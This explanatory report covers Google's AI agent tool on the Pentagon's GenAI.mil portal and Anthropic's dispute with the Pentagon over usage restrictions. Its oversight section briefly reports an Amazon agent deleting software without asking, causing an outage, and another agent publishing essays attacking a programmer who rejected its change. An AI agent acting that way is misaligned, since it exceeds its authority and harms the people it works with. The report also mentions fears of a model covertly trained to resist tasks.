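# Google's March 2026 AI agent rollout at the Pentagon and the Anthropic dispute

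## The companies, the Pentagon's AI portal and the events of early 2026

On 10 March 2026, Google gave US Defense Department staff a tool for building AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. The tool, Agent Designer, is available on GenAI.mil, the department's web portal for commercial AI models, for unclassified work only, according to Google's announcement, *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026). The launch came during a dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had refused to drop two contract terms that forbid using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The administration responded by ordering federal agencies to stop using Claude and designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger national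 security systems. Anthropic sued on 9 March. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had by then agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

The department's legal name, set by a 1949 law, is the Department of Defense. In September 2025 President Trump issued an order making "Department of War" a secondary title for correspondence, public communications and other non-statutory documents, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025). Under the order's text (White House, 2025), the older name stays in force in statutes until the law changes, which it has not done so far. The House of Representatives passed a defense bill containing the new name in July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026), but lawmakers had dropped it from the bill by December, as Political Wire's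 *Congress Rejects Trump’s ‘Department of War’ Rebrand* (2026) relayed from the Washington Post. Official releases and some court papers still use "Department of War". Both names refer to the same institution, as does "the Pentagon".

### Language models and agents

Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, all run on large language models. A developer trains such a model on a massive body of data, and the model learns from patterns in that data to produce human-like language. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes Claude in roughly this way in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. The court took the description from facts that neither side disputed, including that a model's answers can diverge from the goals of the people who trained it or repeat mistaken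 judgments from its training data.

A developer turns a model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a file store, a calendar or another program. The user states a goal, and the model works towards it through the tools, choosing each step based on the result of the last, until it judges the task complete. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, gives an example from customer service in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025). An ordinary generative system can tell a customer where an order is, while an agent can process a return by using other software. GAO adds that there is no agreed definition of an agent, and that systems can be more or less agentic. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) offers a serviceable definition for GenAI.mil, describing agents as systems that work "without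 human intervention at each turn".

That last phrase also explains why an agent's errors can do more harm than a chatbot's. A person reads a chatbot's answer before doing anything with it, but an agent may act before anyone checks its work. The California court accepted as undisputed that the risks grow when a model acts with little or no human supervision. How much this matters depends on the job. Google's agents on the portal do office work, such as drafting notes before a meeting. Lethal autonomous warfare is at the other extreme, and Anthropic maintained that Claude could not yet do it reliably.

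### Unclassified and classified networks

The Pentagon keeps different kinds of information on physically and administratively separate systems. Everyday work runs on an unclassified network, NIPRNet. Secret information is kept on another network, SIPRNet, and Top Secret material has its own systems and rules. A company that wants to host a cloud service for unclassified or Secret information needs approval from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's network operator. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sorts the information into "Impact Levels". Level 5, the highest for unclassified data, includes controlled unclassified information, which a law, regulation or policy requires the government to protect. Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret.

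Approval takes two steps. First, a Pentagon office sponsors the service, an accredited outside assessor tests its security controls, and DISA grants a provisional authorization for a stated level. Then the office that wants to use the service must accept the risk for its own data. DISA authorizes individual services rather than whole companies, and even an application that runs on another firm's approved cloud needs its own approval.

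To move from Level 5 to Level 6, a provider must dedicate the entire infrastructure to the classified service and keep it separate from everything else it runs. Users connect to the service through private links to the Secret network. In practice, the company builds a second copy of its product. If that copy is on the company's own premises, the government's industrial security rules for handling classified material also apply. A service approved at the highest level it expects to need automatically receives the lower approvals. Gemini had a place only on an unclassified portal, which did not give Google permission to run it on a Secret network.

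### Where the companies stood at the end of 2025

Anthropic was the company most involved in classified work. US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, which it accessed through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. After 18 months of vetting, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects. Until early 2026 no other company supplied a model of this kind on the Pentagon's classified cloud. Claude was by then "deeply embedded" in classified military systems, including some that US forces used in the Iran war, O'Brien reported in *Anthropic sues in federal court* (2026). Defense contractors had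 also built it into their own products.

The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for Anthropic's commercial customers. For example, it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it contained the two restrictions from the start, so the Pentagon vetted, cleared and hired the company with both in force.

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, for work on agents in "a variety of mission areas" (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic's agreement was for two years. xAI announced its own contract the same day, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025).

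Reports of "$200 million contracts" can mislead, because that figure is a ceiling, not the amount paid. OpenAI's agreement, the best documented of the four, came a month before the joint announcement. GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* reported that the Pentagon committed about $1.9 million at the outset. The contract database HigherGov lists the agreement's potential value as just under $2 million, on the same page as a Pentagon notice that puts it at $200 million. Anthropic also described its award as an agreement to build prototypes. The July contracts show which companies the Pentagon wanted to work with, but they are poor evidence of how much work each company went on to do.

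Google's advantage was its reach. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with Gemini as its first model, and Google Cloud (2025) put the number of potential users at three million civilian and military personnel. Some commands already had access to language models through an Army system, and others through data platforms such as Maven Smart System, but GenAI.mil gave nearly everybody a single site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it in a memo to all personnel (Arroyo, 2025). The portal is approved at Impact Level 5, according to the War Department (2025), so it can handle controlled unclassified information but not classified information.

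The Pentagon planned from the start to offer more than one company's AI on the portal. The official release called Gemini the first of several models. DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025) reports that at the launch Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, confirmed that other companies' products would follow and spoke of taking AI to higher classification levels. The launch came 80 days before the administration broke with Anthropic, so the plans to use several suppliers and to put AI on more highly classified systems predate the break.

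OpenAI had concentrated on unclassified government work until then, according to a news report on LexisNexis. Grant noted in *Google Gemini First Out of the Gate for GenAI in the Military* that a deal announced in late December scheduled xAI's Grok to join the portal in early 2026. ChatGPT and Grok later joined Gemini there, as Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

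The government had authorized Claude for Impact Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, six months before GenAI.mil opened at Level 5, so a lack of security approval did not keep Claude off the portal. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing how to add it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that during those talks the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of the restrictions. The dispute that ended with Claude's removal from classified systems thus began as a negotiation over the unclassified portal where Google's agents later appeared.

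### From the portal's opening to Google's agents

Most of the dates below come from the California court's account of the undisputed facts. Dario Amodei, named in two entries, is Anthropic's chief executive.

- 9 December 2025: The Pentagon opens GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini.
- Late December 2025: A deal to add xAI's Grok to the portal becomes public.
- 9 January 2026: Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.
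- 24 February: Hegseth meets Amodei and gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause.
- 26 February: Amodei refuses in a public statement.
- 27 February, 3:47 p.m.: Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.
- 27 February, a little over an hour later: Hegseth announces that the Pentagon will designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- 27 February, hours after that: OpenAI announces its agreement with the Pentagon.
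- 3 March: Hegseth makes the designation formal, and his letter reaches Anthropic the next day.
- 5 March: The Pentagon's chief information officer gives its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.
- 9 March: Anthropic files two lawsuits, one in federal court in California and one in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.
- 10 March: Google announces Agent Designer for GenAI.mil.

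Google announced its agents on a Tuesday, the day after Anthropic went to court, though accounts often describe the gap as "days". OpenAI had reached its agreement eleven days before Google's announcement, on the same day as the break with Anthropic and before the designation was formal. Trump published his post before Hegseth's deadline had expired.

One day is also too short a time for Google to have built a tool and released it to the Pentagon's workforce in response to a lawsuit. Agent Designer was a new feature of a product that had been on the portal for three months. It ran on unclassified networks, while the systems that would be hardest for the Pentagon to separate from Claude were classified. Google had not yet taken over that classified work on 10 March, but the Pentagon was already considering it. Michael told Bloomberg in an interview for *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents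 for Unclassified Work* (2026) that the department was starting with unclassified networks because most of its users were there, "and then we'll get to classified and top secret". He also mentioned talks with Google about using the agents on classified systems.

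## What Google's agents do and how Pentagon staff use them

Agent Designer is a feature of Gemini for Government, the version of Google's model on GenAI.mil. Users need a common access card (the military's standard identity card) and a computer on the unclassified network to reach it, according to Lopez's *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (2025). A green banner at the top of the page reminds them what they can and can't share there. Agent Designer requires no programming. Staff describe the agent they want in ordinary English, and Gemini builds it.

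### How a user builds an agent

Google's public instructions are for the commercial version of the tool, and the version on GenAI.mil may differ in some details. In the commercial version, according to Google Cloud, the steps are:

1. The user opens Agent Designer and types a description of the job into a chat box. Google recommends stating limits as well as aims, for example by asking for drafts of no more than three paragraphs that never include personal information.
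2. The user chooses which connected data sources the agent can draw on, such as an email account, and uploads any reference documents.
3. Gemini generates a first version, which the user tries out in a preview window.
4. The user corrects it by typing further instructions. For more complicated jobs, a visual editor lets the user divide the work among "subagents", each with its own part of the task.
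5. The user clicks "Create" and starts using the agent, or sets a schedule for it to run on.

Staff should treat an agent's output as a draft and review it before submitting it, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Google Cloud's *Workflow Builder overview*, which covers the tool under a newer name, distinguishes chat agents, which converse with a user, from workflows, which run through a sequence of steps. A workflow can pause for a person's approval, for instance before it publishes a report. Administrators decide which data and tools an organization's agents can use, and ordinary users can't exceed those limits. If administrators haven't allowed a tool for deleting files, an agent can't delete them, regardless of its instructions.

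Some of the Pentagon's agents are very simple. At a July 2026 workshop at Tinker Air Force Base, instructors showed how to build one that answers questions from a single official document, such as the Air Force's rules on dress and appearance, according to Highland's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd*. A supervisor with a question about uniforms would get an answer in seconds, with its source, instead of searching a long document. Such a tool is only loosely an agent, because it just answers questions, much like a chatbot with a saved instruction and an attached document. The published totals of agents on the portal don't separate tools like this from ones that carry out several steps on their own.

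### The ready-made agents and what staff add to them

Bloomberg reported at the launch that Google's agents would automate routine jobs. Eight of the agents came ready-made, and their publicly known tasks include working with meeting notes, preparing budgets and checking proposed actions against the national defense strategy, which sets out the Pentagon's priorities.

The strategy check is the most unusual of these. A language model can compare a proposal with the text of a strategy and point out where the two agree or conflict. But strategies are written in such broad terms that most proposals agree with some part of one. A favorable result would therefore mean only that a proposal fits the wording, and busy staff could easily mistake it for evidence that the proposal is a good idea.

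Staff build the other agents themselves. The Department of War's notice, *Launch of Agent Designer*, suggested agents that write after-action reports, turn images containing controlled unclassified information into memos, or analyze financial data. It also told users they could share a finished agent with their team for immediate use. Kelly gave simpler examples, such as listing action items from a team call, drafting an award submission for an employee, or breaking a large goal into a checklist.

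According to briefing notes on the rollout, some of the unclassified agents could help plan military operations. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the most popular agents include ones that draft a "staff estimate", a formal assessment of what an operation would require, which is part of planning one. In June, Michael, the under secretary who announced the agents, described the portal's users as "the average employee" and not "the warfighters in Central Command", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). These descriptions can both be true, because a planner at a headquarters is also an office worker. An unclassified network keeps secret information from the agents, but their work can still feed into a military decision.

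### How many people use the portal

Three million people have access to GenAI.mil because of their jobs, whether or not they use it. By March 2026, 1.2 million people had used the portal at least once. They had entered 40 million prompts and uploaded over four million documents, and 26,000 people had received training.

This works out at about 33 prompts per user in the three months since the portal opened, or roughly one every three days. The average user had uploaded three or four documents. These averages include both people who tried Gemini once in December and people who work with it all day, so typical use was probably lighter. The number of people trained was about 2% of the number of users.

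More than 1.6 million people had used the portal by 23 June, according to CDAO (2026), and almost 1.7 million had by early July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). These totals include everyone who has ever used the portal, so they would not fall even if many people stopped using it.

Some officials and companies have described similar figures as daily use. In June, Michael said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", and press reports repeated the claim, including Constantin's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026). Google Public Sector's *Defense leaders scale agents for mission advantage*, a Google-sponsored page from November, gives 1.7 million daily users.

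These daily figures are almost certainly too high. In the same month as Michael's remark, Hegseth said that over 1.3 million people had ever used the portal and that they had entered over 77 million prompts, according to AFCEA's *GenAI.mil*, an article that Google also sponsored. If 1.5 million people each entered one prompt a day, they would reach 77 million in 51 days, but the portal had taken six months. James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, gave a more believable estimate in September. He said that 1.7 million people had used the portal and that about half a million of them seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day", as Harper reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (2026). That is about one in six of the people with access, which is still a lot for a system less than a year old.

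Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure larger than Mazol's total for the portal's whole life. Both can't be right if they count the same thing. Mazol may have been repeating the total from July, before ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal at the end of August and perhaps attracted new users. The two officials may also have counted users differently. Until the Pentagon publishes its method, the weekly figure is best read as a sign of growth, not as a measurement comparable with the earlier ones.

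The starting figure of 80,000 users is doubtful too. Michael said the department had just 80,000 AI users in December 2025, but Mazol gave the same number for the start of Trump's second term, eleven months earlier. Yet about 700,000 people used NIPRGPT, an earlier AI system for unclassified information, according to the Special Operations Association of America's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. Some of them complained that the older systems were better than the first tools on GenAI.mil. The portal clearly reached more people than any earlier system, but a rise from 80,000 to 1.5 million probably greatly overstates the change.

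It is also unclear how much of the growth was voluntary. Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, told Nextgov in April that it had been "organic", because the department provides the tools without prescribing their use. But Hegseth's launch email said all personnel were expected to log in and start using the portal immediately. A Navy memo of 28 January directed every command to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April, according to CDO Magazine's *US Navy Mandates GenAI.mil for Enterprise CUI, IL5 AI Use* (2026). Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, said that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything onto the portal, as DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). He doubted that everyone would ever use it, since much of the workforce, such as mechanics, doesn't sit at a computer.

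### How much staff use the agents

Users built over 40,000 agents in the first week, according to Defense One's Google-sponsored page *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*. By mid-April there were more than 103,000, the Pentagon official told Breaking Defense. In late June CDAO wrote of "hundreds of thousands" of agents, but a week later its head, Cameron Stanley, still put the number at more than 100,000, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). The Google-sponsored page, from November, gives a figure of over half a million.

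Sessions are a better measure of work than the number of agents, since an agent takes minutes to build and may never be used. A session is one use of one agent by one person. By mid-April the portal had recorded 1.1 million sessions, or about eleven per agent, and users were adding about 180,000 a week, or fewer than two per agent. A popular agent can have thousands of sessions, so a large share of the others must have been almost unused.

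The portal had about 1.3 million users in April, so even if a different person had run each of those 180,000 weekly sessions, only about one user in seven would have used an agent in a given week. Five weeks after the launch, most people on GenAI.mil were using Gemini as an ordinary chatbot. Comparable figures for later months are scarce. In May, CDO Magazine (2026) relayed a Pentagon post that reported 870,000 agent sessions, fewer than the total for April, so either the post used older data or the two offices count sessions differently.

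Much of the ordinary use is writing and searching. According to Task & Purpose, the Army staff who write doctrine, the official guidance on how Army forces fight, use commercial tools on the portal and use AI to generate ideas, correct grammar and analyze reports from exercises. In June, CDAO moved GAMECHANGER, a search engine covering more than 50,000 defense policy documents, onto the portal.

Computing capacity may limit further growth. According to Harper, Stanley said in September, "We don't have the capacity," and called for models of the right size for each job. An agent that works through many steps generally needs more computing power than a chatbot giving a single answer, so a shortage could affect agents first.

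### The Fort Bragg exercise and other claims of time saved

Nine people took six months to plan an exercise at Fort Bragg, an Army base in North Carolina. Planning a similar exercise with GenAI.mil took six weeks.

Not all of the time saved can be credited to the AI, because the exercises were similar and planners could have reused schedules, orders and lessons from the first. Planning time also depends heavily on the deadline, since staffs tend to take as long as they are given. Nine people working full time for six months comes to 54 person-months, but the labor saved can't be calculated without knowing how many people planned the second exercise and how much of their time it took. The shorter planning time also doesn't show whether the second plan was as good.

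Fort Bragg may not be typical, either. The Pentagon has set up a GenAI.mil Task Force that places technical experts in military units. It has worked with the XVIII Airborne Corps and the 82nd Airborne Division, according to Collins's *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (2026), and both are headquartered at the base. If these experts helped the planners, a unit without such help shouldn't expect the same result. A controlled comparison would randomly assign similar exercises to staffs with and without the portal, count all the hours worked, including those spent checking the AI's output, and have experienced officers grade the plans without knowing which staffs had used the portal.

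The other examples have similar problems. Kliger's team told Nextgov that a user at Navy Recruiting Command cut the time to build a personnel database from several years to three months. But the "several years" must be an estimate, since nobody built the database the old way. At the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, a laboratory director drafted statements of work in hours instead of weeks and helped to secure $1 million in last-minute funding. This is quite plausible, since language models are best at first drafts, but it is one person's good result, selected by the department.

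Google's promotional material is even weaker evidence. Google Public Sector's *From backlogs to battle-ready* (2026) describes an agent that cuts the time to validate a parts order to under three minutes, from between 45 minutes and a day or more. The article acknowledges that employees of the consulting firm Accenture built this agent and the others it describes as proofs of concept, outside GenAI.mil.

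Glassman told DefenseScoop that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains, and compared this to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with PCs. His argument is reasonable for the department as a whole but much less convincing for a single recurring task. The Pentagon writes many of the same reports every year, and it could record how long each one takes and how many corrections it needs.

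### Errors, training and oversight

Language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, and agents can make this worse by spreading errors and making them harder to notice. If an agent built on the uniform rules gets a rule wrong, the whole force could get the same wrong answer, whereas previously one squadron would have been wrong and the next one right. Highland's account of the Tinker workshop presents this uniformity of answers as an advantage. Errors are also harder to notice when an agent reads a spreadsheet, extracts a figure, calculates a total and writes a memo. A mistake in the first step appears in the memo as an ordinary number, and the reviewer has no particular reason to check the spreadsheet.

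Agents that can change things carry a further risk. Breaking Defense recounted a case, first reported by the Financial Times, in which an Amazon agent called Kiro reportedly upgraded a piece of software by deleting it and starting again, without asking anyone. This caused a 13-hour outage. In another case, a programmer rejected an agent's proposed change to a public software project, and the agent responded by publishing essays that accused the programmer of prejudice against AI. Neither happened at the Pentagon, and an agent that drafts award submissions couldn't do comparable damage, but the potential for damage grows as administrators connect agents to more systems.

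In response to these concerns, Robert Malpass, a deputy chief digital and AI officer, pointed to a team that tests the safety and reliability of work processes that include AI. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense cited the agents' authorization at Impact Level 5, the approval for controlled unclassified information. That authorization covers security controls, which help protect the data but don't ensure that the agents summarize it accurately. According to Edwards, the department is also testing agents that would automate parts of its software approval process, so AI would handle some of the paperwork behind such authorizations.

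Michael replied in June that there is "risk in everything" and that the portal has guardrails and clear policies. He compared it to a web browser, which staff can also misuse and which department policy also restricts. Browser rules cover what employees look up, so the comparison doesn't address the main danger with an office agent, which is that an employee follows every rule and still passes on something false. Andrew Mapes, another official in the AI office, argued that moving slowly is also dangerous because adversaries would get ahead, but that argument is stronger for weapons and intelligence than for meeting notes.

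Officials and Google rely most on human review as a safeguard. Jonathan Hudgins of Google told AFCEA that the agents he sees are generally low-risk and administrative, and that people still check the output. How well this works depends on whether reviewers know what to look for, and few have had training. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for training and there was a waiting list, according to DefenseScoop. Even if all of them had completed a course, they would have made up about 3% of the portal's users at the time. The portal also has free on-demand training for each model, as Lopez noted, so people can learn the basics without waiting for a seat.

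The Army's staff college has offered more thorough teaching on a small scale. Its 48-hour elective taught 130 students how language models work and then had them build agents for their next units, according to Hauck's *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (2026). Nearly two thirds started with little or no experience using AI in an operational setting. Most of the students were mid-career officers, and the wider workforce was probably no better prepared at the start.

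Weak review could matter most in reports to Congress, which uses them to supervise the department. Michael gave the example of an annual report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time and that AI could help finish in five. Glassman described a team that had lost people and could no longer produce a required report in the usual way. He told them to use GenAI.mil and do their best, and about a week later they returned with what they called their best report in five years. The team was judging its own work, and outsiders can't check the claim because Glassman didn't identify the report. Cutting 200 hours of work to five removes some of the slow reading in which an employee would have noticed a wrong figure. Glassman also said that the department had lost "some really, really good people" in its recent staff cuts, and those may be the same people who could have spotted the error.

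Upkeep will become a problem later, because military personnel change jobs every two or three years and an agent built around one person's habits may be left with colleagues who don't know how it works. Joshua Marcuse, Google's director of defense strategy, told AFCEA that agents interacting with other agents are an emerging security problem. The AFCEA article, which Google paid for, also quotes a warning from two military writers, Aaron Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, that agentic decision-making can compound risk when commanders lose control of processes they don't understand.

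There appears to be no published audit or independent evaluation of GenAI.mil itself. The closest is a advisory from the Pentagon's inspector general, *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information* (2026), which raised concerns about how the department's offices mark controlled unclassified information. The inspectors did the work between April and August 2025, before the portal opened, so the advisory doesn't evaluate Gemini or its agents. Its concerns are still relevant because the portal's rules depend on users being able to tell from a document's markings whether they may upload it, and users had uploaded more than four million documents by March.

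## The contract clause Anthropic refused and how the talks failed

According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its Washington case, the Pentagon first insisted on permission for "all lawful uses" in September 2025, when talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil began. The department had by then used Claude Gov for about six months and, as far as Anthropic knew, had never objected to the two restrictions. The new clause would also have applied to the department's contractors and subcontractors.

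A supplier that accepts such a clause gives up its own list of forbidden uses. Only the law then limits what the department may do with the model, and the department's own lawyers are the first to interpret it. If the law changes, the permitted uses change too, without any change to the contract. Anthropic's terms would have prohibited the two banned uses even if Congress had expressly allowed them.

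### Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026

In a six-page AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth extended the demand on Anthropic to every AI supplier. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He told the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July.

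The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, mention surveillance of Americans or say who decides whether a use is lawful. It discusses usage policies in the same paragraph as "ideological 'tuning'", under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". These are different complaints, because slanted answers are a fault in the product, while a usage policy is a term of sale that doesn't affect the answers.

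Much of the document is about speed. Hegseth wanted the military to be using new models within 30 days of their public release, and he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Developers use "alignment" to mean getting a model to do what people intend. Anthropic had the opposite priority on this point, since it objected to autonomous weapons largely because it considered Claude too unreliable for them.

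One of the strategy's seven priority projects was to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The project made Anthropic's ban a practical issue, but it doesn't prove that the Pentagon wanted what Anthropic had banned, because an agent can advise on a strike without choosing the target or firing the weapon. The memorandum also left Michael, who led the talks for the Pentagon, little room to compromise, since any exception for Anthropic would have gone against a written order from his superior.

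### Training, live monitoring and contract terms

A developer can limit what people do with a model by training it to refuse some requests, by running software that monitors incoming requests, or by having customers agree to a usage policy. The commercial version of Claude has all three protections, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Claude Gov has them in a different form.

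Anthropic shapes the model through training before delivery. For example, ordinary Claude may refuse to work with classified material, so Anthropic trains Claude Gov to handle it. After delivery the model is static. Anthropic can't send it updates and has to train a new model to replace it. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the model test each replacement before anyone uses it in operations.

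Live monitoring is much weaker on Claude Gov than on the commercial product, where it can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, it only records a risk score for each prompt. It can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

The bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare were purely contract terms. Anthropic couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts, see what the model was doing, alter it, or shut it down. If an office had used Claude for a banned purpose, Anthropic would have had to find out before it could seek the remedies open to any supplier whose customer breaks a contract.

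This makes it hard to accept that the restrictions gave Anthropic a technical veto. It also means they offered less protection than many people in the public debate assumed. They depended on officials honoring the contract even though nobody outside could check. They still have some value, because large organizations do consult their lawyers, and an employee who objects to an order can point to a written ban.

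The government's best reply, as Lawfare summarized its court argument, was that it had come to distrust Anthropic and feared undisclosed guardrails that would enforce the company's private morality. A company that can't change a deployed model could still train the next one to resist certain tasks, and testers could miss this because no test covers every situation. But the same risk would have remained if Anthropic had signed, because the clause governs how the customer may use a model, not how the company trains it. This distrust is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it does little to explain why the Pentagon needed this clause.

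### Anthropic's case for the two restrictions

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave the fullest public version of the company's argument. Amodei supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. He objected that some mass domestic surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record is harmless enough by itself, and before AI nobody had the staff to read them all. A capable model can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life, for millions of people.

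If Amodei is right about the law, "all lawful uses" conflicts with "no mass surveillance" because the department could conduct mass surveillance without breaking the law. He gave this answer to officials who said the law already protected Americans, and he made the same point to Michael in private.

Amodei made a narrower argument about weapons. He objected to using current models in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person, because the models make too many mistakes and could kill American troops or civilians. He accepted that such weapons might become critical to the defense of democracy, and he called the partly autonomous ones in use in Ukraine vital to it already. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but Amodei wrote that the Pentagon hadn't accepted.

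This was Anthropic's strongest argument, because a manufacturer knows better than the buyer whether its product is fit for a purpose. In an email of 15 January, Amodei presented all of his proposed guardrails as a result of "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and not as second-guessing of the military. That description fits the weapons ban but only partly fits the surveillance ban. Anthropic did have one technical argument for the surveillance ban, that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. But its main argument was about privacy and democracy, and an AI company has no more authority on those questions than anyone else.

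Anthropic doesn't need special authority to decline a sale. Amodei conceded that the Pentagon could choose suppliers closer to its own views, and he offered more than once to help replace Claude. He wrote that, to his knowledge, neither restriction had held up any military use of the model.

### The Pentagon's case for "any lawful use"

Michael held that a company can't sell AI to a military department and then stop it from doing what military departments do, according to a Fortune profile (2026). In the talks he argued that the government should have the final say on how it uses the technology, a person familiar with the discussions told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hegseth argued the same point on democratic grounds when he announced the penalties, contrasting the president and the American people with "unelected tech executives".

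There are good reasons for this position. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can easily remove the head of a private company. Anthropic's restrictions were fairly modest, but another supplier's might not be, and a department that buys from four AI companies could end up with four lists of forbidden uses. Planners would have to know which model each tool used and what its maker allowed, whereas a single legal standard is much easier to teach and follow.

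The Pentagon also denied wanting the banned uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and was asking only to use Claude for all lawful purposes, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*.

The Pentagon may have refused on principle to put the denial into the contract as Anthropic wanted, since a department may reject a supplier's right to set conditions even when it accepts the conditions. Differing definitions may also explain the refusal. Fortune (2026) suggested that the dispute could rest on what each side meant by "autonomous" and "surveillance". "Human involvement" might mean that a person approves every strike, or only that a person switched the system on. Officials might also not regard the analysis of purchased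 data as surveillance. Parnell's statement could therefore be sincere and still leave room for things that Amodei wanted to rule out.

The two sides argued in public, but the government contract at the center of their dispute stayed hidden, so outsiders couldn't settle the matter by reading its terms. The Intercept (2026) sued for the contract under the Freedom of Information Act.

The veto argument was strongest in the short term. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, but in mid-February an official admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because the other companies were "just behind" in specialized government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). When only one company supplies a tool, its terms of sale limit what the customer can do. The usual solution is a second supplier, and the Pentagon was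 already looking for one by then.

### The emails from December to February

Amodei and Michael negotiated largely by email from 4 December 2025. In the emails, which became public through the court record, they stayed polite and traded draft language but disagreed about the main point from the start. Early on, Amodei offered to help move the Pentagon off Claude if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong supplier.

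In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he hoped Anthropic was closer to engaging "with your revised POV", according to The Next Web (2026). Amodei instead repeated his two restrictions. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". He also rejected treating defensive weapons differently from offensive ones, saying that distinction didn't exist for the Pentagon. In another email, he asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases".

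The Pentagon was asking Anthropic for a lot of trust, because the clause would have remained in force after both men had left their jobs. Anthropic, in turn, was asking the Pentagon to trust a company with strong views about war to interpret two loosely worded bans reasonably in cases neither side had thought of.

Meanwhile, both sides were talking in public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies, and he gave an interview to the New York Times on 12 February. Hegseth said that the department wouldn't use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the "noise". Michael later cited Anthropic's publicity as a reason to distrust the company, although his side had also been briefing reporters.

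On 15 February, Axios reported that the Pentagon was threatening to cut Anthropic off. An official described a culture clash with the company and called it the most "ideological" of the AI labs. At 10:27 that Sunday night, Amodei wrote to Michael that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic negotiates with the Pentagon*. In the correspondence, he also objected that the Pentagon's draft seemed to remove his red lines completely.

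### Three disputed incidents

The government later pointed to three incidents as evidence that Anthropic was an unreliable supplier. The two sides describe each of them differently.

In a risk memorandum of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He said in a later court declaration that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the department at that meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the red lines.

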